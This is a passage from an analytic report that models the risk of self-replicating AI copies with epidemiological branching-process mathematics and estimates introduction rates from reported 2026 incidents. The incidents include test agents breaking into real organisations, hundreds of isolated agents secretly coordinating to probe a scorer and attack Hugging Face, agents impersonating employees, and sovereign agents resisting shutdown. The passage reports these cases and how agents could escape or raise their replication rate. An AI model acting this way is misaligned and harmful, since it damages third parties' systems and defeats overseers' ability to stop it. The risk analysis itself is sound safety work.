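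Burden can also mean work or cost. Cadotte's example starts with 100 authorised coding agents in two pools. Each agent makes one attempt to create a successor and then leaves. Each attempt produces at most 0.75 authorised successors on average, so the agents and their successors make at most 100/(1 − 0.75) = 400 attempts on average. In one pool, an attempt has a 1% chance of producing an unauthorised agent that takes four units of work to quarantine. In the other, the chance is 5% and the work is one unit. The expected work per attempt is 0.04 units in the first pool and 0.05 in the second, so the expected total is at most 400 × 0.05 = 20 units.

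Combining the worst chance, 5%, with the worst cost, four units, would give a ceiling of 80 units, although neither pool has both. Adding one unit for opening a case at the first escape raises a ceiling of 20 units to 21, regardless of how the escapes depend on one another. If the service also admits one new agent from outside per generation, the expected work keeps growing, so there is no fixed ceiling for the whole future.

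### The same average can hide a much worse year

An average of 10,000 copies a year could mean about 10,000 every year, or none in 99 years out of 100 and a million in the other. Cadotte uses Markov's inequality: if a quantity can't be negative, the chance that it reaches a level θ is at most its average divided by θ. With an average of 10,000, the chance of a million or more copies in a year is therefore at most 1%. It is exactly 1% in the second case, so nobody could prove a smaller upper limit from the average alone.

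Knowing how the number of successors varies between copies gives a much better estimate than knowing only the mean cluster size. At R = 0.9 the mean cluster has ten copies, so by Markov's inequality the chance of a cluster of 1,000 or more is at most 1%. The actual chance is about 1 in 100,000 with Poisson successors and about 1 in 650 with k = 0.1. The 1% limit is about 1,000 times the actual chance in the first case and about 6.5 times in the second.

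The average predicts the yearly total better when introductions are numerous and independent. With 1,000 expected introductions a year, the average total is 10,000 copies, and the standard deviation is about 1,000 with Poisson successors and about 3,000 with k = 0.1. With only ten expected introductions a year, the average total is 100 copies, and the standard deviation is about 100 with Poisson successors and about 300 with k = 0.1. With so few introductions, a run of quiet years would be weak evidence that the average is low.

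A low average in every generation doesn't limit how large a population can eventually become. Cadotte constructs a population with a constant inflow, where a fair coin flip in each generation decides which of two sets of rules reproduction follows. Under either set alone, the population would settle down. With the coin, its average settles at about a fifth of its starting size. But when the two sets alternate, the population roughly doubles every two generations, and a long enough series of flips will contain alternating runs of any given length. The population is therefore certain to pass any given limit eventually. This may take a very long time, since a thousandfold rise needs about 20 alternating flips in a row, and any given 20 flips have about a two in a million chance of alternating throughout.

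*Precise Large Deviations For The Total Population Of Heavy-Tailed Subcritical Branching Process* (2024) studies how likely totals far above the average are in a subcritical process with immigration and heavy tails. Heavy tails mean that extreme numbers turn up far more often than they would under a Poisson distribution. Introductions of AI copies could behave this way if a single leak led thousands of people to launch the same model on the same day. Mitov and Yanev consider batches of newcomers whose sizes vary so much that the average size is infinite. λ would then be infinite too, and λ/(1 − R) would give no useful estimate.

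## How likely is at least one very large cascade among many introductions?

The opening calculation for 100,000 escapes works for any number. If each of N independent introductions has a chance p of growing into a large cascade, the chance that all of them fall short is (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one large cascade is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

When p is small, 1 − p is almost equal to e^(−p), which gives a more convenient version:

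P ≈ 1 − e^(−Np)

Np is the expected number of large cascades, and in this version the risk depends only on Np. A thousand introductions, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a large cascade, carry practically the same risk as a million with a 1 in a million chance each. When N = 1/p, the expected number is one, but P, the chance of at least one, is only 63%. There is a 37% chance of no large cascade, a 37% chance of exactly one and a 26% chance of two or more, which brings the average up to one. The chance of at least one is 50% when N = 0.69/p.

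While Np is small, P is close to Np, so doubling the number of introductions nearly doubles the risk. Once Np is large, more introductions add little risk. For example, going from 3/p introductions to 6/p raises P only from 95% to 99.8%.

We can calculate the chance of at least one large cascade even though nobody knows the number of introductions, N, in advance. Suppose introductions arrive independently at random times, their expected number is λ, and each independently has probability p of causing a large cascade. The number of large cascades then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λp, and the chance of at least one is exactly 1 − e^(−λp). The formula would not hold if many introductions shared a cause, such as a single leak.

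### The same 10,000 copies, with a 1% or a 79% risk

If the number of successors per copy follows a Poisson distribution with R = 0.9, each introduction has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of reaching 1,000 copies. Across 1,000 introductions, the expected number of cascades that large (Np) is 0.0099, and the chance of at least one is about 1%. If the number of successors is very uneven across copies (k = 0.1) at the same R, each introduction has about a 155 in 100,000 chance. Np is then 1.55, the chance of at least one large cascade is 79%, and the chance of two or more is 46%.

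The expected total is 10,000 copies in both cases, so it doesn't show whether a large cascade is likely. An even chance of at least one large cascade takes about 70,000 introductions with Poisson successors, but only about 450 with k = 0.1.

How much k matters depends on the size that counts as large. These are the chances of at least one such cluster among 1,000 introductions at R = 0.9:

| Size that counts as large | Poisson successors | k = 0.1 |
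|---|---|---|
| 100 copies | practically certain | practically certain |
| 1,000 copies | 1% | 79% |
| 10,000 copies | practically zero | 0.1% |

About 17 clusters are expected to reach 100 copies under Poisson successors and about 16 under k = 0.1. These numbers are so close that even a good record of how often clusters reach 100 copies wouldn't be enough to determine the risk at 1,000.

The number of introductions needed for an even chance of a 1,000-copy cascade also depends heavily on R. With Poisson successors, it falls from about 70,000 at R = 0.9 to 460 at R = 0.95 and 42 at R = 0.99. At R = 0.5, the number is too large to reach in practice, even with k = 0.1.

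### How epidemiologists make the calculation

In early February 2020, almost all known COVID-19 cases were in China, and other countries wanted to know how likely travellers were to start an outbreak. Boldog, Tekeli and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment of Novel Coronavirus COVID-19 Outbreaks Outside China*, estimated this in three steps. They first modelled the epidemic outside the closed areas of Hubei province to estimate the cumulative number of cases, C. They then used travel data to estimate θ, the chance that any one of those cases would mix with a particular country's population. Finally, they modelled the spread from each arrival as a Galton–Watson process in which the number of successors follows a negative binomial distribution, with a k of 0.64 and a local R above one.

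If z is the chance that one arrival's line dies out, the risk from i arrivals is 1 − z^i. This is the formula above, with 1 − z as the chance p. Since i is uncertain, Boldog and colleagues averaged the risk over a binomial distribution of arrivals. The result is the same formula again, because each case in China amounts to one try with a chance θ(1 − z) of starting a lasting outbreak abroad:

risk = 1 − (1 − θ(1 − z))^C

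Boldog and colleagues put θ for Japan at about 1 in 4,150 with normal travel. In their worked example, θ falls by 64% when travel drops by 20%, entry screening catches 40% of infected arrivals and exit screening catches 25%. With 600,000 cases in China, Japan would then expect 52 infected arrivals instead of 145. But at a local R of 1.4, each arrival would have about a 23% chance of starting a lasting outbreak, so at least one lasting outbreak would still be practically certain. For Thailand, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, they found that at 600,000 cases only measures that stopped most arrivals reduced the risk much, unless R was very small.

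They found that countries with few travellers and a high R gained most from reducing arrivals further, while those with many travellers and a low R gained most from reducing R. This is because a country with many arrivals is on the flat part of the formula's curve, where halving arrivals changes little. Close to R = 1, though, the chance per arrival falls quickly as R falls, from 23% at R = 1.4 to 7% at R = 1.1.

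Their calculation can't be applied directly to subcritical AI copies. It defines a "major outbreak" as a line that never dies out. Below R = 1 every line eventually dies out, so the calculated risk is zero for any number of arrivals. A useful estimate would instead give the chance that a cascade reaches a stated size.

Arino, Bajeux and colleagues (2020), in *Quarantine and the risk of COVID-19 importation*, simulated infected people arriving in a place with no active cases. They followed each run for three months and did 1,000 runs for each combination of settings. In one set of runs, the infected people all arrived together, and R was 0.8 (lockdown), 1.2 (eased restrictions) or 2.5 (uncontrolled spread). The share of runs with a major outbreak depended strongly on R. At an R of 1.2, four newly infected arrivals had roughly an even chance of starting one. If each infected a fellow passenger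 on the way, making eight, the chance rose to about three in four. The formula gives the same figure, since two groups of four, each with an even chance of not starting an outbreak, would both fail to start one a quarter of the time.

In another set of runs, people arrived one at a time, on average between once a day and once every 50 days, and R ranged from 0.5 to 2.5. When someone arrived every 40 days on average, the chance of an outbreak was roughly 40% to 80%, depending on R. When someone arrived at least every three days on average, 99% of runs had an outbreak, whatever the value of R. Arino and colleagues concluded that whether local transmission begins depends more on the rate of importation than on local conditions.

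That conclusion depends on counting a single local infection as an outbreak. Severity still depended on R. With one arrival a day, 13.1% of the population was infected within three months at R = 2.5, compared with 0.02% at R = 0.5. Similarly, for AI copies with R = 0.5 and Poisson successors, ten introductions would give a 99% chance that at least one copy starts a successor, but no realistic number of introductions would produce a cascade of 1,000.

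In the model, quarantine that stops a fraction c of infected people from reaching the community while infectious reduces arrivals from λ to (1 − c)λ. For two weeks of quarantine, c was about 70% when 90% of cases went undetected and 90% when only 10% did. In the example with k = 0.1, these reductions would lower the 79% risk to 37% and 14% respectively.

*Introduced cases, spread of infection in a community and travel control measures* (Arino, Djuikem and Hurford, 2026) provides another check on the formula. At R = 2, one infected arrival led to an outbreak in about 33% of simulations, and six arrivals led to an outbreak in about 90%, close to the 91% the formula predicts. This agreement only confirms the arithmetic, because the simulated arrivals are independent by design.

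In the 2026 model, when R is below 1, local infections rise in proportion to arrivals, as in the formula λ/(1 − R). When R is above 1, the version of the model without chance events gives nearly the same final epidemic for any number of arrivals greater than zero. Reducing arrivals can then help only by making it less likely that any line takes hold. A stream of introductions that is harmless on average could therefore become far more dangerous if R rose above 1 in even one cluster.

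### A change before the cluster dies out

So far R has stayed fixed within each cluster, but it can change before a cluster dies out. Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003), in *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, modelled this for animal diseases that occasionally infect people. Each infection with the original strain causes a Poisson-distributed number of further infections, with a mean R below one. Each new infection has a chance μ of carrying a mutated strain whose R is above one. An epidemic can begin only if a mutant appears before the original strain dies out and the mutant's line survives.

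*A general framework for modelling the impact of co-infections on pathogen evolution* cites the oral polio vaccine as a real example of this danger. The vaccine contains a live virus designed to have an R below one, but the virus can evolve to spread more easily.

The number of chances for a change is the number of successors. Taking the λ introductions away from the expected total of λ/(1 − R) copies leaves λR/(1 − R) successors. When μ is small,

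expected number of changes ≈ λ × μ × R/(1 − R)

Some changed lines still die out early. Suppose, with invented figures, that μ is 1 in 100,000 and that the changed copies have an R of 1.5, which gives a line a 58% chance of survival with Poisson successors. For 1,000 introductions, the two routes to a large cascade compare like this:

| R before any change | Successors | Chance that a changed line takes off | Chance of a 1,000-copy cascade with no change |
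|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.6% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 9,000 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.99 | 99,000 | 43% | practically certain |

At R = 0.5, almost all the risk comes from copies changing. That risk depends on the average total, which was of little use for assessing the first route. Dispersion matters mainly because it affects whether a changed line survives. If the changed copies also had a k of 0.1, only about 7% of their lines would survive, and the 5% in the middle row would fall to 0.6%.

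Antia and colleagues found that the chance of an epidemic depends most strongly on the R of the original strain, rises roughly in proportion to μ, and depends only modestly on the R of the mutant. They tried mutants with an R of 1.2, 1.5 and 1,000. Raising the mutant's R from 1.2 to 1,000 increases its line's chance of survival from 31% to nearly 100%, a factor of about three. Raising the original strain's R from 0.5 to 0.99 multiplies the number of chances for a mutant to arise by 99.

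They warned about monkeypox for the same reason. The smallpox vaccine gives about 85% protection against monkeypox, so R rises as vaccinated people become a smaller share of the population. They argued that this could markedly increase the chance of a dangerous mutation even while R stays below one.

The table may still understate the importance of R, because it uses the same μ in every row. To cross the threshold, a change has to multiply R by more than 1/R, which *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution* calls the critical fitness. Reaching the threshold takes a doubling of spread at R = 0.5, an 11% increase at R = 0.9, and about a 1% increase at R = 0.99. Small improvements are probably more common than large ones.

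Requiring several changes has the opposite effect. In the simplest multi-step version of the 2003 model, intermediate mutations bring no benefit until the last one arrives, and the chance of an epidemic is roughly proportional to μ raised to the number of steps. The chance also becomes more sensitive to R. Going from R = 0.5 to R = 0.9 multiplies the number of successors per introduction by nine, which makes a one-step change about nine times as likely and a two-step change about 81 times as likely. An epidemic is more likely than in this version if the intermediate mutations help a little, and less likely if they are harmful.

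### What a run of failures is worth

In Arinaminpathy and McLean's simulation, an infection took off after 6,173 introductions. They compare repeated introductions to tossing a coin with an unknown chance p of heads, and ask how large p could be if N introductions have all failed. N failures in a row have at least an even chance of happening if p is no more than about 0.69/N, which is the earlier rule for an even chance solved for p instead of N. This limit is 0.7% after 100 failures and never reaches zero, so no number of failures proves that emergence is impossible.

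They add that failures beyond the first 100 provide little information, because the limit on p has by then fallen by 98%. That is reasonable for judging whether p is small, but misleading if thousands more introductions are coming. If p were 0.7%, the next 1,000 introductions would almost certainly include a takeoff. After 10,000 failures, the limit would be 0.007%, and at that p the risk from the next 1,000 would be about 7%. Past failures of AI copies would be weaker evidence than this if newer models had a higher p.

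### What could lift an AI copy above the threshold?

A comparable change in an AI copy would have to raise R above one, and its successors would have to inherit it. Installing a stronger open-weight model for its successors would qualify, as would finding an unknown vulnerability in a common device and passing on the method. A stolen key with an unusually large budget wouldn't normally qualify, because the successors would have to share the budget. The key would let one copy produce unusually many successors, but k already accounts for that kind of variation.

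Some changes in R would come from outside the copies. Antia and colleagues distinguish genetic changes in a pathogen from ecological ones, such as a change in how people behave. Similarly, if a developer publishes a stronger model or a researcher discloses a vulnerability, R could rise for every copy able to use it. The chance of such an event doesn't depend on how many copies have already run, so it would be wrong to multiply it by the number of successors. The danger depends on whether any copies are running when the change comes or arrive soon afterwards, and with a steady stream of introductions, some probably would be running or arrive soon.

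Even for changes that copies make themselves, mutation is a loose comparison. Mutations are random, and in the 2003 model each new infection is one chance to mutate. Software can copy itself without errors, so accidental improvements should be very rare. But an agent can look for improvements on purpose for as long as it runs. The number of chances to improve might then depend more on total running time than on the number of copies. By that measure, ten copies that each run for a month have far more chances than 100 copies that each run for an hour.

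Deliberate search also makes μ hard to guess. A more capable model would probably have both a higher R and a higher μ. But copies of the same model would tend to try the same things, so 9,000 of them could repeat the same failed search. And while a mutation passes only to descendants, a copy that found a better method could send it to copies in other clusters, so one discovery could raise several clusters above the threshold together.

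Defenders can reverse some changes. *Risk factors for the evolutionary emergence of pathogens* models pathogens that can mutate in both directions and finds that frequent mutation back to the poorly adapted strain can bring a supercritical process below the threshold. Patching a vulnerability could have a similar effect more quickly, because a widely installed patch lowers R for every copy that relies on the flaw. It would not affect copies that had switched to a stronger published model.

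## How often are AI copies introduced, and by which routes?

Nobody has measured the introduction rate, λ, for AI copies. Splitting it into two factors at least shows which figures are missing:

λ = number of exposures × chance that one exposure becomes an introduction

An exposure is one occasion on which a copy could appear, such as a test run of an agent or a theft of model weights. As in Cadotte's ceiling on the burden, the calculation multiplies the number of opportunities by the chance of escape. Each route needs its own calculation because the exposures have little in common. A laboratory may run hundreds of thousands of agent tests a year, each with a tiny chance of an escape, while a theft of weights may happen once in many years and then lead to thousands of introductions.

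If n independent exposures have produced no introductions, the second factor, the chance of an introduction per exposure, is unlikely to be above 3/n. At that chance, n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. This limit is more cautious than the earlier one of 0.69/N, at which the failures had an even chance of happening.

### Public weights run by strangers

Most people who run an open-weight model do not introduce AI copies, because they chat with it or run it as an agent on a computer they can switch off.

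Downloads are a poor measure of how often AI copies are introduced. An automated system may download the same model every time it starts a new server, while a single download can end up on thousands of machines. It would be more useful to count the agents that people leave running unattended with tools, an internet connection and some way of getting more computing power.

Suppose people download capable open-weight models 10 million times a year, one download in 1,000 leads to an unattended agent of this kind, and one such agent in 100 becomes a copy. That makes 100 introductions a year. All three figures are invented. If each of the last two could be ten times too high or too low, the number of introductions could be anywhere from 1 to 10,000 a year. At R = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the chance of at least one cascade of 1,000 copies within the year would then range from 0.16% to practically 100%.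 A perfect count of downloads would hardly narrow this range, since nearly all the uncertainty is in the other two figures.

The chance per download can also change abruptly. While every public model is too weak to set up a working successor, none of these agents can be a copy, so λ for this route is zero however many people download the models. Once a developer publishes a strong enough model, the chance becomes positive for everyone who downloads it. One model in Anthropic's household-device study completed the whole cycle on emulated devices, so the chance may no longer be zero.

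### Stolen or leaked weights

For stolen weights, λ is the number of thefts or leaks multiplied by the number of launches that follow each one. One theft in ten years, followed by 10,000 launches, averages 1,000 introductions a year, the same as the steady stream in the earlier examples, but nine of those ten years would have none.

*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario set in 2026 and 2027, illustrates how launches could multiply. In February 2027 China steals a leading American model, and the US government responds by letting agents that run on the model carry out cyberattacks. Some of these agents rent computing power from cloud companies. One of the companies, or an employee, works out what is running on its machines, extracts the weights and sells access on the dark web. Other people persuade agents to hand over their own weights. Within a month, anybody with enough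 computing power can run the model. In the scenario, most launches come from people who had no part in the original theft, so a count of thefts alone would be of little use for estimating the number of launches.

Evidence about real thefts is hard to get because thieves have good reason to keep quiet and victims may not notice. Even the best-documented incident of 2026 leaves open whether the agents involved came close to accessing model weights. After attacking Hugging Face in July, they compromised some of OpenAI's own infrastructure, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover that part of the incident.

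### Agents that leave a test

Tests are much better documented, because laboratories keep transcripts and disclosed a good deal of what they found in 2026. The natural unit to count is one run of an agent.

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, three Anthropic models had broken into systems belonging to three real organisations, the earliest in April. That is one breached organisation for every 47,000 runs. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, although Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Axios later corrected its story to say that, according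 to Anthropic, the models had not "escaped".

None of the three cases looks like an introduction, since each model was working inside a test run that its operators could end. The closest to one was a malicious software package that one model published, which stayed online for about an hour and was run by 15 real systems. According to Axios, the package's code stole credentials but had no AI system of its own, so those 15 systems weren't successors.

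If there were no introductions in 141,000 runs, the 3/n rule limits the chance to about 2 in 100,000 per run. Ten million similar runs a year, an invented number, would then produce at most about 210 introductions, and the true number could easily be zero. But the limit could be too low, because it treats every run as a real chance to get out. If only 1,000 of the runs had a working internet connection, the limit for a connected run would be 0.3%, about 140 times as high. On the other hand, Anthropic tested the models without the safeguards it adds to its public products, and it says those would have blocked the behaviour.

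The UK's AI Security Institute had a much smaller set of runs, but in these the internet access was deliberate. It found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). MINT Research's *AI Security and Loss of Control* (2026) reports that one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, so an average over all models would be a poor guide to any one of them. OpenAI's filters against dangerous cyber activity were off in the runs with its models. The actions included the attempt to get malware into an open-source project and the reuse of a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public.

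These actions broke rules, but MINT Research describes nothing that amounts to a model running beyond its operator's reach. If none of the 122 runs produced an introduction, the upper limit on the rate is about 2.5% per run, more than 1,000 times Anthropic's limit. Both limits rest on a count of zero, so the difference comes entirely from the number of runs and doesn't show that the institute's tests were more dangerous.

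Other disclosures report incidents but not the number of runs that produced them. Babel's *A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US* lists four outside targets that OpenAI's agents tried to hack in May and June. They succeeded against one, a statistics portal for Australia's Medicare system. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian news report, says that Google DeepMind and Meta also disclosed cybersecurity tests in which agents got past restrictions and attacked real organisations. These cases show that the problem isn't confined to one company. Without the number of runs, they can't be used to estimate the chance of an incident per run or to compare laboratories, since ten incidents in a million runs is a lower rate than two in a thousand.

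### Forty agents that were told never to give up

In October 2026 the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents respond to an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to problems that don't exist, supposedly from FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. It also told them repeatedly never to stop. Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI hasn't independently verified this.

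On 20 October about 40 of the agents began probing Epoch AI's real website, according to *Gemini*, an Italian report from TecnoAndroid. In three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a decoy set up by Epoch AI, along with 487 messages, some in the names of real employees. The testers then moved the exercise to a local copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. From 26 October Epoch AI agreed to further tests in which the agents had internet access. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* counts three events and reports that the agents accessed no private data. Trajectory Labs suspended its tests on 2 November, according to *Niewinny asystent?* from the Polish site Geekweek.

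The agents got past several barriers, but Trajectory Labs could still end the runs, so this wasn't an introduction under the off-switch reading. Depending on the unit, the afternoon's activity could count as 36,411 requests, 40 agents or one faulty test setup, and only the last is anything like an independent try. The result is also hard to apply to ordinary use, because an agent given an impossible task and told never to give up is probably much more likely to break rules than one booking a hotel. Ordinary agents might still produce more introductions overall, because there are so many more of them.

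### Why 700 agents are one event

The Hugging Face attack involved far more agents. METR sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test's automated scorer worked.

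Some of the seven hundred agents found a way to Hugging Face, and the rest joined because those agents told them about it. METR also found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. The attack probably would not have happened if OpenAI had kept the agents apart.

Counting all 700 as independent introductions would make the estimate of λ far too high and far too certain. One event in a year is compatible with a true rate anywhere from one event every 40 years up to between five and six a year. Seven hundred independent events in a year would put the rate between about 650 and 750 a year. At R = 0.9 and k = 0.1, 700 independent introductions would have a 66% chance of causing at least one cascade of 1,000 copies, compared with 0.16% for a single introduction.

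Neither percentage describes what happened in July, because OpenAI could still shut the agents down and eventually did. If all 700 had got out together, it would be best to treat that as one event starting with 700 copies, and to record the two numbers separately. The number of copies matters for the potential damage and the average total, while the number of events matters for estimating how often escapes happen. The copies would also share most of their weaknesses, so a defence that worked against one would probably work against nearly all of them.

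### How many introductions would anyone notice?

By late November 2026, no publicly known test incident was a clear introduction under the off-switch reading. The looser reading, which covers any unauthorised behaviour, gives more than a dozen candidates, most of them among the institute's ten runs. To count as copies, those agents would also need to start another agent, and it isn't clear that any of them could have.

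A count of zero is better evidence about tests than about the rest of the world. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organisations its models had broken into, and neither had noticed. OpenAI noticed what its own agents were doing only six days after Hugging Face had locked them out. In both cases somebody had transcripts to check. Far more agents run in ordinary deployments, for companies and private users who may never read a transcript. If people discovered only one introduction in ten, a year with none on record would still be compatible with about 30 introductions.

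Counting every suspicious event would overstate how often AI copies are introduced. After disruptions in November at Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration, the US homeland security secretary said a technology contact believed superintelligence could be responsible. Investigations pointed to ordinary technical faults, including a router installation and a software bug. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, the companies and officials have reported no evidence of malicious AI activity.

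### Agents launched to keep themselves going

Some people may want an agent to run without them. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wrote about this possibility in a November 2026 report. Euronews' *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarises his argument as a warning about agents that never stop.

Hayum calls the agents in the summer's incidents "persistent". He reserves "sovereign" for agents that pursue their own survival independently of human oversight, and he warns that these could acquire computing power, replicate across networks and resist shutdown. Sovereign agents that can replicate count as copies in this report, but most persistent agents do not.

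Digi24 lists three ways an agent might become sovereign. Someone could tell it to survive, it could receive a task so long or difficult that the task never ends, or it could conclude that staying in existence is the best way to carry out its mission. Only the first is a deliberate launch, and in the other two cases the operator may not have intended a sovereign agent. The newsletter Hyperdimensional's *on the loose* similarly argues that a capable agent with a long-term objective may find it rational to protect its access to computing power, money, credentials and copies of itself, because losing them would hinder the objective. The argument is plausible but includes no estimate of how often this would happen. Trajectory Labs' agents had an endless task, and the known result was an attack on a website.

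In accounts of the CNAS report, the main evidence of deliberate launches is Conway, a platform that appeared in February 2026. Its developers claimed to have built an AI that could support itself, reproduce and evolve without human help. *Najveći rizik AI su agenti koji teže sopstvenom opstanku bez nadzora*, an article in the Serbian newspaper Novosti, also includes Hayum's caveat that agents had limited abilities at the time but have improved considerably since.

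Conway shows that somebody wanted to launch such agents and was willing to advertise it, but it doesn't provide a rate of introductions. To estimate one, we would need to know how many agents people launched on the platform, how many of them outlasted their starting money, and whether any set up a working successor. We would also need to know whether the platform's operator could switch them all off. If it could, even a thousand agents on Conway would count as zero introductions under the off-switch reading.

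A government could launch copies too. According to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026), US Army Cyber Command has a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE to develop agents that enter an opponent's network, copy themselves to other devices and later erase themselves. In one scenario the Army showed contractors, an agent on a laptop makes versions of itself for an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. Nobody outside the programme knows whether it has produced a working tool.

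Such an agent would start out under the Army's authority but without the network owner's permission. It would become an introduction once the Army could no longer stop it. The agents are supposed to communicate with the Army as little as possible, which would make them hard to recall and so more likely to become introductions. That risk would be lower for an agent that reliably erased itself, because it would have little time to start successors.

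Deliberate launches could matter a great deal even if they are rare, because the person launching the agent wants it to get away and can supply money, rent a server and try again if the first attempt fails. If most of these attempts succeeded, a few hundred a year would produce more introductions than ten million test runs would at the upper limit on the rate per run from Anthropic's record.

### Criminals and other people's models

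On 26 October, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* on a malicious agent that looks for exposed language models, which their owners have left open to anyone on the internet, and recruits other agents for a cryptomining operation. This is probably the 2026 incident closest to an introduction, because somebody seems to have released an agent to use other people's systems without their permission.

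Whether the operation was an introduction depends on who can stop the agent and on what the recruited models can do. If a hijacked model only answers the first agent's questions or mines cryptocurrency, it is a resource, like a stolen computer. If it can recruit other models, it is a successor, and the operation is a cluster. Either way, the operation counts as at most one introduction, however many models the agent recruited.

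For the same reason, exposed model servers count as targets, not as exposures in the formula for λ. Having ten times as many would make it easier for each copy to find somewhere to spread, which raises R, but it wouldn't by itself introduce any copies.

Criminals also use AI tools that stay under their control. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* cites an FBI alert of 13 November about hackers using ARTEX, an open-source framework that automates break-ins from reconnaissance to data theft. A hacker who can stop the program hasn't introduced a copy. That could change if the hacker let the program start further instances on machines it had broken into and then lost track of them. The unit to count is therefore the campaign, since all the break-ins in one campaign may depend on the same person and servers. The alert confirms that such campaigns exist, but how many lose control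 of their tools is unknown.

### One author's forecast of the first wave

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* forecasts when introductions would begin. In its scenario, a developer builds the first AI capable of replicating without human control in early 2026. The first wave of copies comes about six months later, when somebody publishes the weights of a sufficiently capable model. Some people run it with too few safeguards, and others deliberately release it with instructions to replicate, usually with some cryptocurrency to get started. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running, with 70% trying to make money and 20% engaged in cyberwarfare, mostly with help from states. By spring 2027, about a million copies are running.

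These figures are one author's judgement, from a scenario meant to start a debate. The timing already looks wrong, since no such population was publicly known in late November 2026 and 100,000 copies would be hard to miss. This absence is weaker evidence against the route itself, which could open later.

The forecast also can't give a value for λ, because it counts copies, not introductions. If R were 0.9 and each copy lasted a week, keeping 100,000 copies running would take 10,000 introductions a week, or more than half a million a year. But in the scenario, copies earn money to pay for more copies, and their number rises tenfold in about five months. That implies an R above one, so a handful of introductions could have been enough. The most useful part is probably the author's view that people launching agents for profit would produce more copies than accidents would, which fits with a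 launch being much easier when somebody helps.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one in July could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet. IBTimes UK notes that cybersecurity experts have questioned how realistic this is. Amodei was describing what a swarm could do once it was loose, and he did not estimate how often one would get loose.

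The table separates observed counts from upper bounds and guesses. The upper bounds assume that the runs were independent and that each gave the AI a real chance to escape.

| Route | Unit to count | Figure | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public weights | Unattended agents that can start others | 1 to 10,000 introductions a year, from invented inputs | Guess |
| Stolen or leaked weights | Thefts, and launches after each | 1,000 introductions a year on average, from invented inputs | Guess |
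| Agents leaving a test | Test runs | No clear introduction in more than 141,000 Anthropic runs | Observed count |
| Agents leaving a test | Test runs | About 2 introductions per 100,000 runs, from the Anthropic review | Upper bound |
| Agents leaving a test with internet access | Test runs | About 2.5% per run, from the UK institute's 122 runs | Upper bound |
| Agents leaving an ordinary deployment | Agent tasks | About 30 a year, if people notice one in ten and none is on record | Guess |
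| Deliberate launch by private people | Agents with their own funds that nobody can switch off | One platform, Conway, with an unknown number of such agents | Observed count of platforms only |
| Deliberate launch by a state | Agents that the state can no longer stop | One known programme, with no working tool known | Observed count of programmes only |
| Criminal use of other people's models | Campaigns | One reported recruiting agent, possibly an introduction | Observed count of candidates |
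| All routes together | Copies running | About 100,000 by November 2026, in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Guess |

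## How many successors could one AI copy make today?

In laboratory tests in 2026, AI agents broke into a machine and set up a working language model there in up to 81% of attempts. R is the number of successors that a copy starts before it fails or somebody shuts it down. The tests don't measure R, because each covered a single attempt on a machine that researchers had prepared, and nobody tried to stop the agent.

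### From a success rate to R

In Crawley and Tanaka's model without collaboration, the success rate is only one of three quantities that determine R:

R = κq/μ

q is the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the average number of copies that a success adds, and μ is the share of copies lost in each interval. An interval is the time one attempt takes. The formula holds when the losses come at the end of the interval.

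Suppose that 80% of attempts succeed and each success adds one copy. If a copy lasts for ten attempts on average, μ is 10% and R is 8. But R can still be below one when 80% of attempts succeed in a test. If only one attempt in ten finds a machine that the copy could use, q is 8% and R is 0.8. Fast shutdown can also bring R below one. If 90% of copies disappear in each interval, R is 0.89, even if every attempt finds a usable target. If the shutdown comes before the attempt ends, only one copy in ten completes its first attempt, and R is 0.09.

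When each success adds one copy, R is the average number of usable machines a copy tries in its lifetime, multiplied by the success rate per machine. For R to be above one, a copy must try an average of more than 1.2 usable machines at a success rate of 81%, more than three at 33%, and about 17 at 6%.

### Success on a prepared machine

In 2025, none of the models that the UK's AI Security Institute tested could carry out the whole process of copying itself. *RepliBench*, by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, splits that process into 201 tasks in four areas: acquiring resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up copies on other computers, and keeping access to those computers. The models navigated computing providers' websites well but struggled to set up copies and keep them running.

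High scores on separate tasks don't imply a high q. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups in *RepliBench*. That score is the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds, so a 7% chance per try is enough for a score of 50%. A copy would also have to complete all the steps in a row, and if it had a 90% chance at each of ten steps, it would complete all ten only 35% of the time.

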